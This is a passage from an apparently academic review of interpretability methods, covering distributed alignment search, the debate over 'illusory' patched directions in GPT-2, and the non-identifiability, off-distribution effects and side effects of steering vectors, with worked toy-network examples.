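Patching single units has a different weakness, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate with a small network. It decides whether two inputs, p and q, are both 1. Its hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four possible inputs.

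Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ stores p and h₂ stores q. Copying h₁ from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) should then produce a yes, but the new sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still no. The patch fails because the hidden layer is (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes the two variables. After rotating the layer back, one coordinate is p and the other is q, and every patch has the predicted effect. The network therefore does store p and q separately, although the first patch seemed to show otherwise.

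Geiger and colleagues therefore proposed searching for the rotation. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), starts from an algorithm that the network might be following. One of their tasks presents four objects, w, x, y and z. The correct answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs, (w, x) and (y, z), or in neither, and no otherwise.

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables. Here it checks whether w = x, checks whether y = z, and compares the results.
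2. The researcher chooses a place in the network and the number of dimensions that each variable may occupy there.
3. For many pairs of inputs, the researcher works out what the algorithm would answer if one variable took its value from the second input. Suppose that in the first input w and x match but y and z do not, so the answer is no. In the second input, w and x do not match. With only that variable copied over, neither pair matches and the answer becomes yes. This "yes" is the training label.
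4. A program runs the network on both inputs, rotates the two activations, copies the chosen coordinates from the second into the first, rotates the result back and lets the network finish.
5. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs agree with the labels as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. It was 100 per cent in this task.

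*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to patch. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) presents DAS as ordinary patching after a change of axes, with one group of coordinates for each variable and another for activity that does not affect the behaviour.

### How the hypothesis enters the instrument

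*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes DAS as a "what-then-where" method because the researcher first decides what the network computes and then looks for where it does so. The labels in step 3 are the tested theory's predictions of how the network should respond to an intervention, and training selects the intervention that best produces this response. A probe's labels, by contrast, describe the input, and whole-state patching uses no labels.

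This weakens one of the main arguments for interventions, that nobody trained the network to give the predicted output after a patch. Although nobody trained the network's weights to do so, the patch itself was trained to produce that output, so success on the training pairs is weak evidence. For the same reason, finding unit 2 in the three-unit network would prove little if we had searched for any direction that changes the output.

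DAS can still fail, because it only searches for a rotation and cannot add new computation to the network. No rotation will produce the predicted change if the two activations don't differ in a way that could cause it. Success is stronger evidence about the network when a single rotation has to fit more varied pairs.

Testing on new pairs also helps, because a rotation that has only picked up accidental features of the training pairs should do worse on others. Makelov and colleagues observed this in the name task. When they trained DAS on prompts with only two names, the learned directions worked much better on those prompts than on a test set with many names.

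But a test on new pairs cannot show that the network normally uses the learned direction, because the direction may change the output by a route that works for every input, including new ones.

Perfect accuracy also does not settle which variable the direction represents. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied a language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another, using sentences that differed by one word. DAS found a part of the activation that seemed to represent whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". Its accuracy was 100 per cent. Further analysis, which compared this result with a rival set of variables, showed that this part could be divided into one representation of each word, so it stored the two words and not the relation between them. The representations in the four-object task could not be divided in this way.

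### Mixed directions in the three-unit network

In the three-unit network, with h = (x, 0, x) and output (0, 2, 1)·h, a patch can succeed by the wrong route. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 is an equal mixture of unit 1, which has no effect on the output, and unit 2, which is always 0. Patching along it from the run with x = 5 into the run with x = 3 changes the activation from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3). The output is then 2·1 + 3 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched unit 3.

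Only unit 1 differs between the two runs, and only unit 2 affects the output, so patching either unit alone does nothing. But a patch along the mixed direction changes both units together. The difference in unit 1 therefore causes a change in unit 2, which changes the output.

A short formula covers every direction. When x changes by one, the activation changes by (1, 0, 1), and its position along a direction d changes by d·(1, 0, 1). The patch moves the activation by that amount along d, and each step along d changes the output by d·(0, 2, 1). The effect per unit of change in x is therefore

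e(d) = (d·(1, 0, 1)) × (d·(0, 2, 1)).

| Direction d | Change along d when x rises by 1 | Change in output per step along d | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | −1.41 | −1 |
| (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) | 1.15 | 1.81 | 2.08 |

The first three directions are perpendicular to one another, and their effects add up to 1, the effect of patching the whole state. The same is true of unit 3, (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2, whose effects are 1, 1 and −1. Patching the whole state moves the activation along both mixed directions, so their effects cancel, but patching only one of them leaves its effect in place.

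The last direction in the table has the largest possible effect, (1 + √10)/2, or about 2.08. It lies halfway between (1, 0, 1), the direction in which the input moves the activation, and (0, 2, 1), the direction that affects the output most. A patch along it from x = 5 into x = 3 gives an output of about 7.2, although neither run contains a number larger than 5. A researcher who trained a direction only to raise the output as much as possible would get this one rather than unit 3.

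Makelov and colleagues call (1, 1, 0)/√2 illusory, but they also show that the label depends on the axes. Take as new axes

(1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3.

On these axes, the activation is (0.71x, −1.22x, 0) and the output weights are (1.41, 0, 1.73). The first coordinate now carries x to the output, the second has no effect on it, and the third is always 0. Units 3, 1 and 2, respectively, had these roles before. The supposedly illusory direction has become the faithful one, but the network still computes the same function, so its behaviour doesn't favour either description.

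They argue that the choice is less arbitrary in a language model. Turning an illusory direction into a faithful one would require mixing activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. Since MLP layers and attention heads seem to do different kinds of work, keeping them separate gives simpler explanations. This is a reason to prefer some variables, but it rests on a general view of how these models are organised, not on the result of the patch.

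### A learned direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the name task. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names in the opening clause. If the patch changes the signal for the position of the repeated name, the model should switch from the correct name to the repeated one. They used DAS to learn one direction in the inner activation of the layer 8 MLP, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Both places lie between the heads that send the position signal and the name movers that use it. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

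They measured how much each patch reduced the difference between the scores for the correct name and the repeated name. A reduction of 0 per cent means no change, and 100 per cent means the difference disappears on average. A negative figure means the model became more confident in the correct name.

| What they patched | Reduction in the score difference | Answers that switched to the repeated name |
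|---|---|---|
| Whole inner activation of the MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Causally connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Causally disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part of that direction that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

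The results for the MLP layer resemble those for the mixed direction. Replacing the whole activation there slightly strengthened the correct answer, while patching a single direction removed nearly half of the model's preference for it. Removing the part of the direction that cannot reach the later network eliminated most of this effect, although patching that part alone did nothing.

The names, objects, places and sentence pattern in the test set were all new, so memorisation does not explain the effect. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, patched along a newly learned direction, and added the resulting change to the output of the real layer. This reduced the score difference even more than the original direction had. In the beaker study, the swap failed in a network with random weights, which helped to show that the swap's success depended on the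 trained network. Here DAS succeeded even though the randomised layer had learned nothing, because the position signal reaches the layer through the residual stream and random weights preserve enough of it for DAS to use.

The direction in the residual stream did much better under closer examination. Its effect hardly changed when the team removed the part that the name movers cannot read. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The heads already known to send the position signal were the only heads whose output along this direction depended on the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues therefore accept that DAS can find faithful directions. They recommend using it on the residual stream, through which all information at a position must pass, and checking which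 components write to the direction and read from it.

They are more cautious about the word "illusion" than their paper's title suggests. They admit that calling an explanation illusory requires some idea of the true explanation, and they have no general definition of that. The MLP layer might really contain two position signals that cancel out. They find this unlikely because their argument implies that almost any MLP layer between two communicating components will contain such a pair, and it would be strange if all these layers carried strong signals that cancelled almost perfectly.

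### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the label. They first applied the test that Makelov and colleagues had used on GPT-2 to unit 3 of the small network, the one direction everyone had considered faithful. The test removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the later network and checks whether the effect remains.

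Only activity along (0, 2, 1) affects the output, and the component of unit 3 in that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20 per cent of the effect remains, so unit 3 is also an illusion by this test.

The calculation depends on the length of the remaining vector, which Wu and colleagues did not rescale to the usual length of one. Rescaling gives (0, 2, 1)/√5, and a patch along this vector has an effect of exactly 1, so unit 3 passes, although Wu and colleagues thought that rescaling would make it look even worse. The mixed direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes after rescaling, because this network has only one output and the readable part of every direction lies along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, which is more than unit 3 does. Wu and colleagues are therefore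 right that the test cannot separate the faithful direction from the mixed one in this network, with or without rescaling.

They argue more generally that inputs can move the activation in many directions, and that later layers need not use all of them. A faithful direction may therefore have a part that later layers ignore. They also observe that the small network can be said to compute x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. The three terms correspond to the effects of 1, −1 and 1 along the two mixed directions and unit 3. In their view, finding one of these copies with DAS reveals a fact about the network.

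They argue that the GPT-2 direction, which changes only 4.2 per cent of the answers, is the result of a failed search rather than an illusion. In their study of the language model Alpaca, DAS reached about 85 per cent. They also warn that a reduction in the score difference can exaggerate a patch's effect. If a patch lowers the probability a model gives one name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score difference halves although almost nothing has changed.

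This warning is correct, but GPT-2's preference in the name task was much stronger. It favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a reduction of 46.7 per cent brings this down to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had also pointed out that several components share the position signal, so changing one will rarely switch the answer. Wu and colleagues' own experiments support this point, because when they applied DAS to single heads in layer 8, the accuracy was 0 per cent for every head, including the two that contributed most when they studied the heads together. A component with low accuracy may therefore still contain relevant information.

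Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to change facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that the hypothesised algorithm here is simply "return the other prompt's answer", which many directions could achieve for a single pair. They would never accept such a result as evidence of where a model stores a fact. The experiment still shows that success on the training data proves little, but it does not show that DAS misleads people who test it properly.

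The two teams largely agree about the measurements. In the reply's own version of the name task, DAS reached an accuracy of about 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and about 4 per cent in the MLP layer. The teams disagree about how to describe an effect that appears when patching a direction but not when patching the whole layer. Wu and colleagues say that a convincing example would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

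### When a part does more than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) made this question quantitative. DAS often changes the output more than whole-state patching at the same place. On CausalGym, a set of 29 language tasks for comparing such methods, DAS's published scores were typically two to three times as high. Tanyel and Ayvaz asked whether this gap might come from the training itself, rather than from DAS isolating the relevant variable from interfering information, as many researchers would conclude.

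They proved that the pattern in the three-unit network holds much more widely. If a researcher divides an activation into perpendicular parts and patches each separately, the effects add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. The sum is exact when the output depends linearly on the activation and approximate when the patches are small. Patching one part can therefore change the output more than patching the whole activation only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

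The proof also gives the largest effect that a single direction can have. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, and let w be the vector whose entries show how strongly the output responds to each unit. Patching the whole state has an effect of w·Δ, and the best direction has an effect of

(w·Δ + |w||Δ|) / 2,

where |w| and |Δ| are the lengths of the vectors. This is always larger than w·Δ unless w and Δ point the same way. If the angle between them is θ and the whole-state effect is positive, the best direction does (1 + 1/cos θ)/2 times as much as the whole. In the three-unit network, θ is about 72 degrees and the formula gives 2.08. For language-model tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last activation before the output, for which the formula gives about 3.3.

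DAS is usually trained with cross-entropy, which encourages such directions. This penalty keeps falling as the probability of the desired answer approaches one, so a direction that makes the model more confident than it would be on the second input itself scores better than one that reproduces the model's normal confidence.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and on 90 tasks, including the name task. They began with the last activation before the output, where whole-state patching must have the same effect as replacing the entire input. DAS had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model.

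They then changed only the training objective, keeping the network, the location, the inputs and the initial directions the same. The new objective penalised DAS for producing an effect larger or smaller than the whole-state effect. The median distance from the whole-state effect was now 3 per cent, so the difference came from the objective.

Another feature that changes along with the relevant one could reduce the whole-state effect. In several CausalGym tasks, for example, the two inputs differ in the subject noun itself as well as in whether it is singular or plural. When Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs that kept the noun the same, the excess remained about as large. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.

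The excess also persisted on new inputs. DAS still exceeded the whole-state effect in all 13 cases with new sentence patterns in the name task, and in 223 of 224 cases with new prompts about cities and other entities. The excess often disappeared, though, when the new sentences were constructed very differently. Held-out tests can therefore rule out effects specific to the training examples, but not a push that works for all examples of the same kind.

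Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 combinations of layer and word position in six of the smaller models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when they also patched another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the entire input.

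One of their examples is a film review whose verdict depends on words such as "cherished". Patching the whole activation at that word in layer 10 of a small model moved the verdict by 9 per cent of the total effect. Patching only the direction found by DAS moved it by 86 per cent. When Tanyel and Ayvaz prevented the patch from changing which words the later layers attended to, the figure for DAS fell to 9 per cent. The learned direction had worked mainly by making later layers attend to a word that would otherwise have received little attention. Across all the places they studied, changes in attention accounted for 58 per cent of the excess but only about 10 per cent of the whole-state effect.

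The choice of target mattered here too. When the objective was to match the effect of replacing the entire input, the learned effect still exceeded the whole-state effect at most places, because one place normally contributes only part of the full-input effect. The learned effect was close to its target when the objective was to match the whole-state effect of the place itself.

Interchange intervention accuracy measures only whether the answer switched, so it can miss these differences. In 317 of the 1,103 cases with an excess before the output, both DAS and whole-state patching switched every answer, so their accuracies were identical even though DAS had moved the output further.

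### What remains of the dispute

If patching a learned direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, that is not better evidence that the direction carries the variable, because the training objective can produce the difference. The comparison supports Makelov and colleagues on one point, which is that the MLP layer in GPT-2 does not contribute the learned direction's effect when the order of the names changes in normal operation. Patching the learned direction reduced the score difference by 46.7 per cent, but replacing the whole layer increased it by 8 per cent.

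However, the comparison does not identify the right direction. The direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as faithful also had a larger effect than the whole state at the same location (140.7 per cent against 123.6). In the small network, (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. An objective aimed at the whole-state effect would stop DAS from overshooting, but it would not determine which direction is the variable. Infinitely many directions in that network have an effect of exactly 1, including unit 3, the mixed direction, (1, 0, 1)/√2 and (0, 2, 1)/√5.

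Whole-state patching also cannot distinguish a dormant pathway from two signals that cancel out. Both descriptions predict the same result for the whole layer because they describe the same activations and weights on different axes. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave this as a question of interpretation. The experiment with random weights shows only that finding such a direction is not enough to establish that training put a position signal there, since DAS found one in a layer that had never been trained. To argue that a model has learned to use a direction, a researcher needs evidence from elsewhere in the network, such as the heads that write to the residual-stream direction and the name movers that read it.

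Whole-state patching is also an imperfect standard, because its result depends on the pair of inputs and the place patched, and it can miss an effect that several places produce only together. If later heads act as backups and compensate for a whole-state patch but not for a patch along one learned direction, the learned direction's effect will look inflated even though the network uses that place.

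## Steering studies: from an effect on behaviour to the meaning of a direction

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) built a steering vector v for formality from 50 pairs of prompts, such as "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" and "Text a friend about how the quarter went". The vector was the difference between the average activations on the formal and informal prompts. They then steered a model with v on new prompts and used a classifier to score how formal the answers were.

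If the answers become more formal, then v affects the model's behaviour. The change shows that the model represents formality along v only if no other vector would have the same effect, the steered network works as it normally does, "formality" correctly describes what changed, and the effect holds across prompts. Each of these assumptions can fail. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, uses steering to draw this kind of conclusion.

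### Other vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath begin with a fact of linear algebra. A small push αv changes the model's logits by approximately αJv, where J is a table of numbers that records how strongly each logit responds to each entry of the activation. Suppose that some vector n has no effect on any logit, so that Jn = 0. Then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv,

and v + n steers the model exactly as v does. So do v + 2n and v − 7n. The vectors with Jn = 0 form the null space of J. If a vector is in the null space for every prompt, collecting more prompts will not help. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that the model's behaviour does not fix them uniquely.

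In the three-unit network, J is (0, 2, 1). Adding (0, 0, 1) to the activation raises the output by 1, and so does adding (5, 0, 1), (0, 0.5, 0) or (−3, 1, −1). All four vectors have the same component along J, namely (0, 0.4, 0.2), and differ only in parts that have no effect on the output.

The same is true in general. If only the null-space part of v is free, then Jv remains identified, and all the equivalent vectors share the part of v that affects the logits. A researcher can also use ordinary activations to choose between v and v + n, since the average difference in activations between formal and informal prompts is v. But that evidence is observational, and an observed difference may include idle parts such as unit 1. Harding's conditions of information and use therefore each rule out vectors that the other allows.

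The size of a real model's null space is less clear. A language model has tens of thousands of logits and only a few thousand numbers in each activation, so J may have no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated its size by running 200 prompts, counting the directions in which the activations varied noticeably, and treating the rest as null space. They found 57 to 63 directions with noticeable variation out of 4,096 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

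This method measures where activations vary, not which changes affect the output. Two hundred activations can't vary in more than 199 directions in any network. In the three-unit network, the method would find one varying direction, (1, 0, 1), and assign unit 2 to the null space, although pushing unit 2 changes the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge they have not verified that the two spaces coincide.

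They also tested behaviour directly, using both models and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random perpendicular vector. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every combination of trait and model. With 50 vectors per trait, it was between 0.08 and 0.29, and below 0.2 in seven of the ten combinations.

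They also obtained a second vector for each trait by principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of activations varies most. The two vectors' effects differed by a d of less than 0.2 in eight of ten cases and no more than 0.25 in the other two. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, which puts them more than 120 degrees apart, yet their effects differed by only 0.19.

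Such comparisons are informative only if each vector clearly changes behaviour relative to no steering, because two vectors that do nothing also give equal scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot the trait scores for v and its perturbed versions from zero strength upwards, and write that steering reliably shifts behaviour. But they report no effect size for steered against unsteered text, and no comparison with unsteered text for the vectors from principal component analysis. The second sentiment vector may therefore not have changed sentiment at all. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the analysis could as easily have returned the opposite vector, which should have roughly the opposite effect. One simple explanation for the match is that neither vector had much effect.

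Venkatesh and Kurapath found the largest differences when they varied the kind of prompt. For truthfulness and agreeableness, d reached about 0.7 on prompts like those used to build the vector. They attribute this to the classifier's scores varying more for these traits, but computing d already involves dividing by the spread of the scores, so more variance should make d smaller.

Their measurements of the logits show that the perpendicular vectors were not in the null space and that the trait classifiers had missed large changes in the output. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as v moved the logits by a further 85 to 105 per cent of the distance v had moved them in Qwen, and 54 to 84 per cent in Llama.

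Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that v and v + p, where p is the perpendicular vector, gave more similar logits than v and a random vector of the same length. In Qwen, the first difference in logits was about 0.7 times the second. But the distances between the vectors are enough to predict this ratio. The distance between v and v + p is the length of p, which equals the length of v. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the distance between v and a random vector is about √2 times the length of v. The ratio of these distances is 1/√2, or about 0.71. In Llama, the ratios were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, so the perpendicular vectors disturbed the logits less than their length would suggest.

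What these tests do show is how little a single trait score can determine. If a politeness score responds linearly to a push, with sensitivities g, then every vector that satisfies

g·v = c

raises it by c. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, these vectors fill a flat region of 4,095 dimensions. Measuring more of the output shrinks the region, and measuring every logit might leave little freedom.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, using 36 sets of questions and a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The vectors pointed in different directions, but steering worked on average, and about equally well for each kind of prompt. A researcher who had tried only one kind might have concluded that a behaviour had a single direction when several would have worked.

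In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that what a researcher can identify depends on the interactions available. They give the example of two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but a magnet separates them. For the refusal of harmful requests, they hold that a successful intervention on activations supports the claim that changing those activations changes refusal under the tested conditions, but does not show that anyone has found the mechanism of refusal.

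### Pushes outside the normal range

If ordinary activations occupy a bounded region, adding a fixed vector to all of them must move some outside it. Grant and colleagues give a related argument about patching in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose ordinary activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that patching coordinates will eventually produce a point outside the region for almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

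They then measured how far three methods moved activations away from the ordinary ones: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching with a version of DAS. They measured this as the average distance the points in one set of activations would have to move to turn it into the other set. All three methods produced activations that differed from the ordinary ones by more than the baseline.

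An off-distribution state can be harmless, so Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are invalid. If a push lies in the null space of the later layers, those layers compute the same thing as before. If the later layers respond only to whether some quantity is positive or negative, changing its size is also harmless. But whether a push is harmless depends on the claim it is used to support. A push that leaves the final output unchanged may still alter the steps in between, which matters if the claim is about those steps.

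They constructed a small network to show how a push can be harmful. To make it concrete, suppose that the network sorts text into polite and blunt. It receives an activation (a, b, c, d) and computes three hidden units, each of which is zero if its formula gives a negative number:

unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5

unit 2 = b − 0.5

unit 3 = a + b − c − d.

It classifies a text as polite if the three units add up to more than zero. There are two ordinary polite activations and two ordinary blunt ones. The steering vector is the average polite activation minus the average blunt one, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

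| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | polite |
| Polite: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | polite |
| Blunt: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | blunt |
| Blunt: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | blunt |
| First blunt activation after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | polite |
| Second blunt activation after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | polite |

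Steering turns both answers from blunt to polite, but the first changes only because of unit 3, which is zero for every ordinary input. A researcher who recorded only the answers would count two successes, even though one depended on a route the network never normally uses. Such a route resembles a dormant direction, which has no influence until an intervention activates it.

An activated route can also cause problems later. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third possible answer, which depends on a number supplied by the context. On ordinary runs, the network gives this answer only when the number exceeds 1.25, but after the first push in the table, it does so when the number exceeds 0.75. Someone who tested the push only in contexts where the number is below 0.75 would miss the change.

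To remedy this, they add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each patch, they average natural activations with the variable values the patched activation should have, and penalise the patched activation's distance from this average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. In simulated data with ten classes, training with a version of this penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting directions transferred better to new classes.

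Grant and colleagues caution that staying close to natural activations reduces the risk of hidden routes but does not remove it. In their example, the network classifies the average of the two polite activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), as blunt because all three units are zero. The remedy also relies on the hypothesised algorithm to decide which natural activations to average. This makes the altered state more realistic but puts more of the theory under test into the intervention.

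Steering makes the problem acute because the added vectors can be very large. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation itself. In the study, a second network, trained to generate realistic activations, moved steered activations back towards natural ones. The steered model's text was then more fluent for the same amount of the intended concept.

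Other studies suggest that straight-line steering differs from how a model normally changes its behaviour. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that steering along the curved surface on which natural activations lie produced outputs that resembled natural ones, whereas straight-line steering produced outputs far from them. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared steering with asking for a behaviour in the prompt. It found that popular steering methods did not reproduce the prompt's effect on activations, partly because the strength of that effect varies from word to word.

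Later layers may correct some of the damage. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural activations occupy separate regions, that later layers pull disturbed activations back into them, and that steering works by moving activations from one region to another. If this is right, an off-distribution push is often less harmful than it looks, but its effect depends mainly on the region where the activation ends up, and pushes in several directions might reach the same region.

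### Labels, judges and side effects

The two prompts about quarterly performance differ in formality, but also in format (an email or a text message) and implied audience (business or a friend). The vector includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts on average, and the researchers chose which difference to name it after. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method trained on them cannot separate the two.

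Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, found a case in which the researcher's label for a direction was seriously misleading. They built a vector by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, and added it to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The questions came from tests of social bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already gave the higher probability, even when that answer was wrong.

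"Towards the answer the model already prefers" therefore describes the vector's effect better than "towards the correct answer". The two descriptions agree on most questions, because a reasonably good model usually prefers the correct answer, so Yu and colleagues chose questions on which they conflict. They found the same pattern with probes that they trained only to rank pairs of wrong answers by the model's preference. These probes picked the correct answer to 70 to 83 per cent of new science questions. Steering towards preferred answers might also help to explain why Roy and colleagues could not correct a single wrong answer by steering, though their models and prompts were different.

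Steering could have confirmed the label "correct" if the researchers had tested only easy questions. It refuted the label because they had a rival description in mind and knew where the two would predict different behaviour.

Scoring steered text introduces more of the researcher's concepts. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used a language model as a judge, giving it the target concept and asking it to classify each answer as normal, related to the concept, or corrupted. The judge agreed with a human annotator 94 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the judge applied the categories correctly, but the annotator had the same instructions and categories, so neither could have reported that the text had changed in some other way.

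*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Its judge compares steered answers with an unsteered one and names the most prominent new concept, without a label fixed in advance. The researchers then check whether the judge names similar concepts for different instructions. The concept still comes from the judge's vocabulary, but it can differ from the one the researcher expected. *MetaSteer* (2026) warns that researchers know too little about how reliable such judges are for steered text, and that a judge may favour behaviour typical of its own model family if that family also supplied the data.

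A vector can also change several behaviours at once. To measure this, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steers one behaviour at increasing strengths while a judge scores the others. The slope of each score against steering strength becomes one entry in a table of side effects. A vector for politeness might have equally steep slopes for politeness and for agreeing with the user, and calling it a politeness vector would then be arbitrary.

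*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven kinds of side effect into one score and found that these effects generally grew as steering became more effective. No steering method did better overall than putting the request in the prompt. If several behaviours change together, the steering result alone cannot show which change reflects the meaning of v. The vectors could still have a meaning, since politeness and agreement may be connected in the model, as they are in people.

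### Effects that depend on the prompt

An average effect can hide large differences between prompts. If a vector makes half of a model's answers 3 points politer and the other half 1 point ruder, average politeness still rises by 1 point. Stable relationships were among Woodward's criteria for a good variable, and v would not meet that criterion. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which the same steering strength was too high for some inputs and too low for others.

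Recent work has tried to predict which steering vectors will be reliable. Each pair of contrasting prompts gives a difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations overlapped less along the steering vector.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 sets of questions. Their best predictor was a ratio of signal to noise,

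|v|² / (S₊ + S₋),

where |v| is the distance between the two averages and S₊ and S₋ are the total variances within the positive and negative sets. If the averages are 2 apart and each set has a variance of 1, the ratio is 2. If each variance is 8, it is 0.25. They defined steerability as the rate at which the model's preference for the intended answer rose with the strength of the push. Its correlation with the ratio was 0.76.

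To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai constructed artificial activations from one direction that carried the contrast and many others that acted as noise. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with the cosine similarity between v and the true direction, but at only −0.33 with the number of noise directions active at a time. This suggests that steering works well when v has recovered the true direction. But the artificial data contained a true direction because they had put one there, so the experiment can't show that a language model has one for politeness. They note that their evidence is correlational and comes only from multiple-choice questions.

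An earlier study, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), seems to contradict them, but the results are compatible. It compared 50 behaviours and found that the separation between positive and negative activations accounted for only 0.2 per cent of the variation in steering success. However, it measured the absolute separation, not the separation relative to the spread, and it scored what the model wrote instead of its preference between two given answers. The signal-to-noise ratio may still predict success less well outside multiple-choice tests.

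Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. Yu and colleagues' experiment suggests another possibility, that the vector is consistent but mislabelled. On a mixture of easy and hard questions, their vector would seem to steer correctness unreliably, because it would help on some questions and harm on others. Its effect would look much more regular if it were described as a push towards the model's existing preference. A researcher who sees an effect vary across prompts should therefore look for a pattern in the failures before giving up on the direction.

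### Doses, controls and surprises

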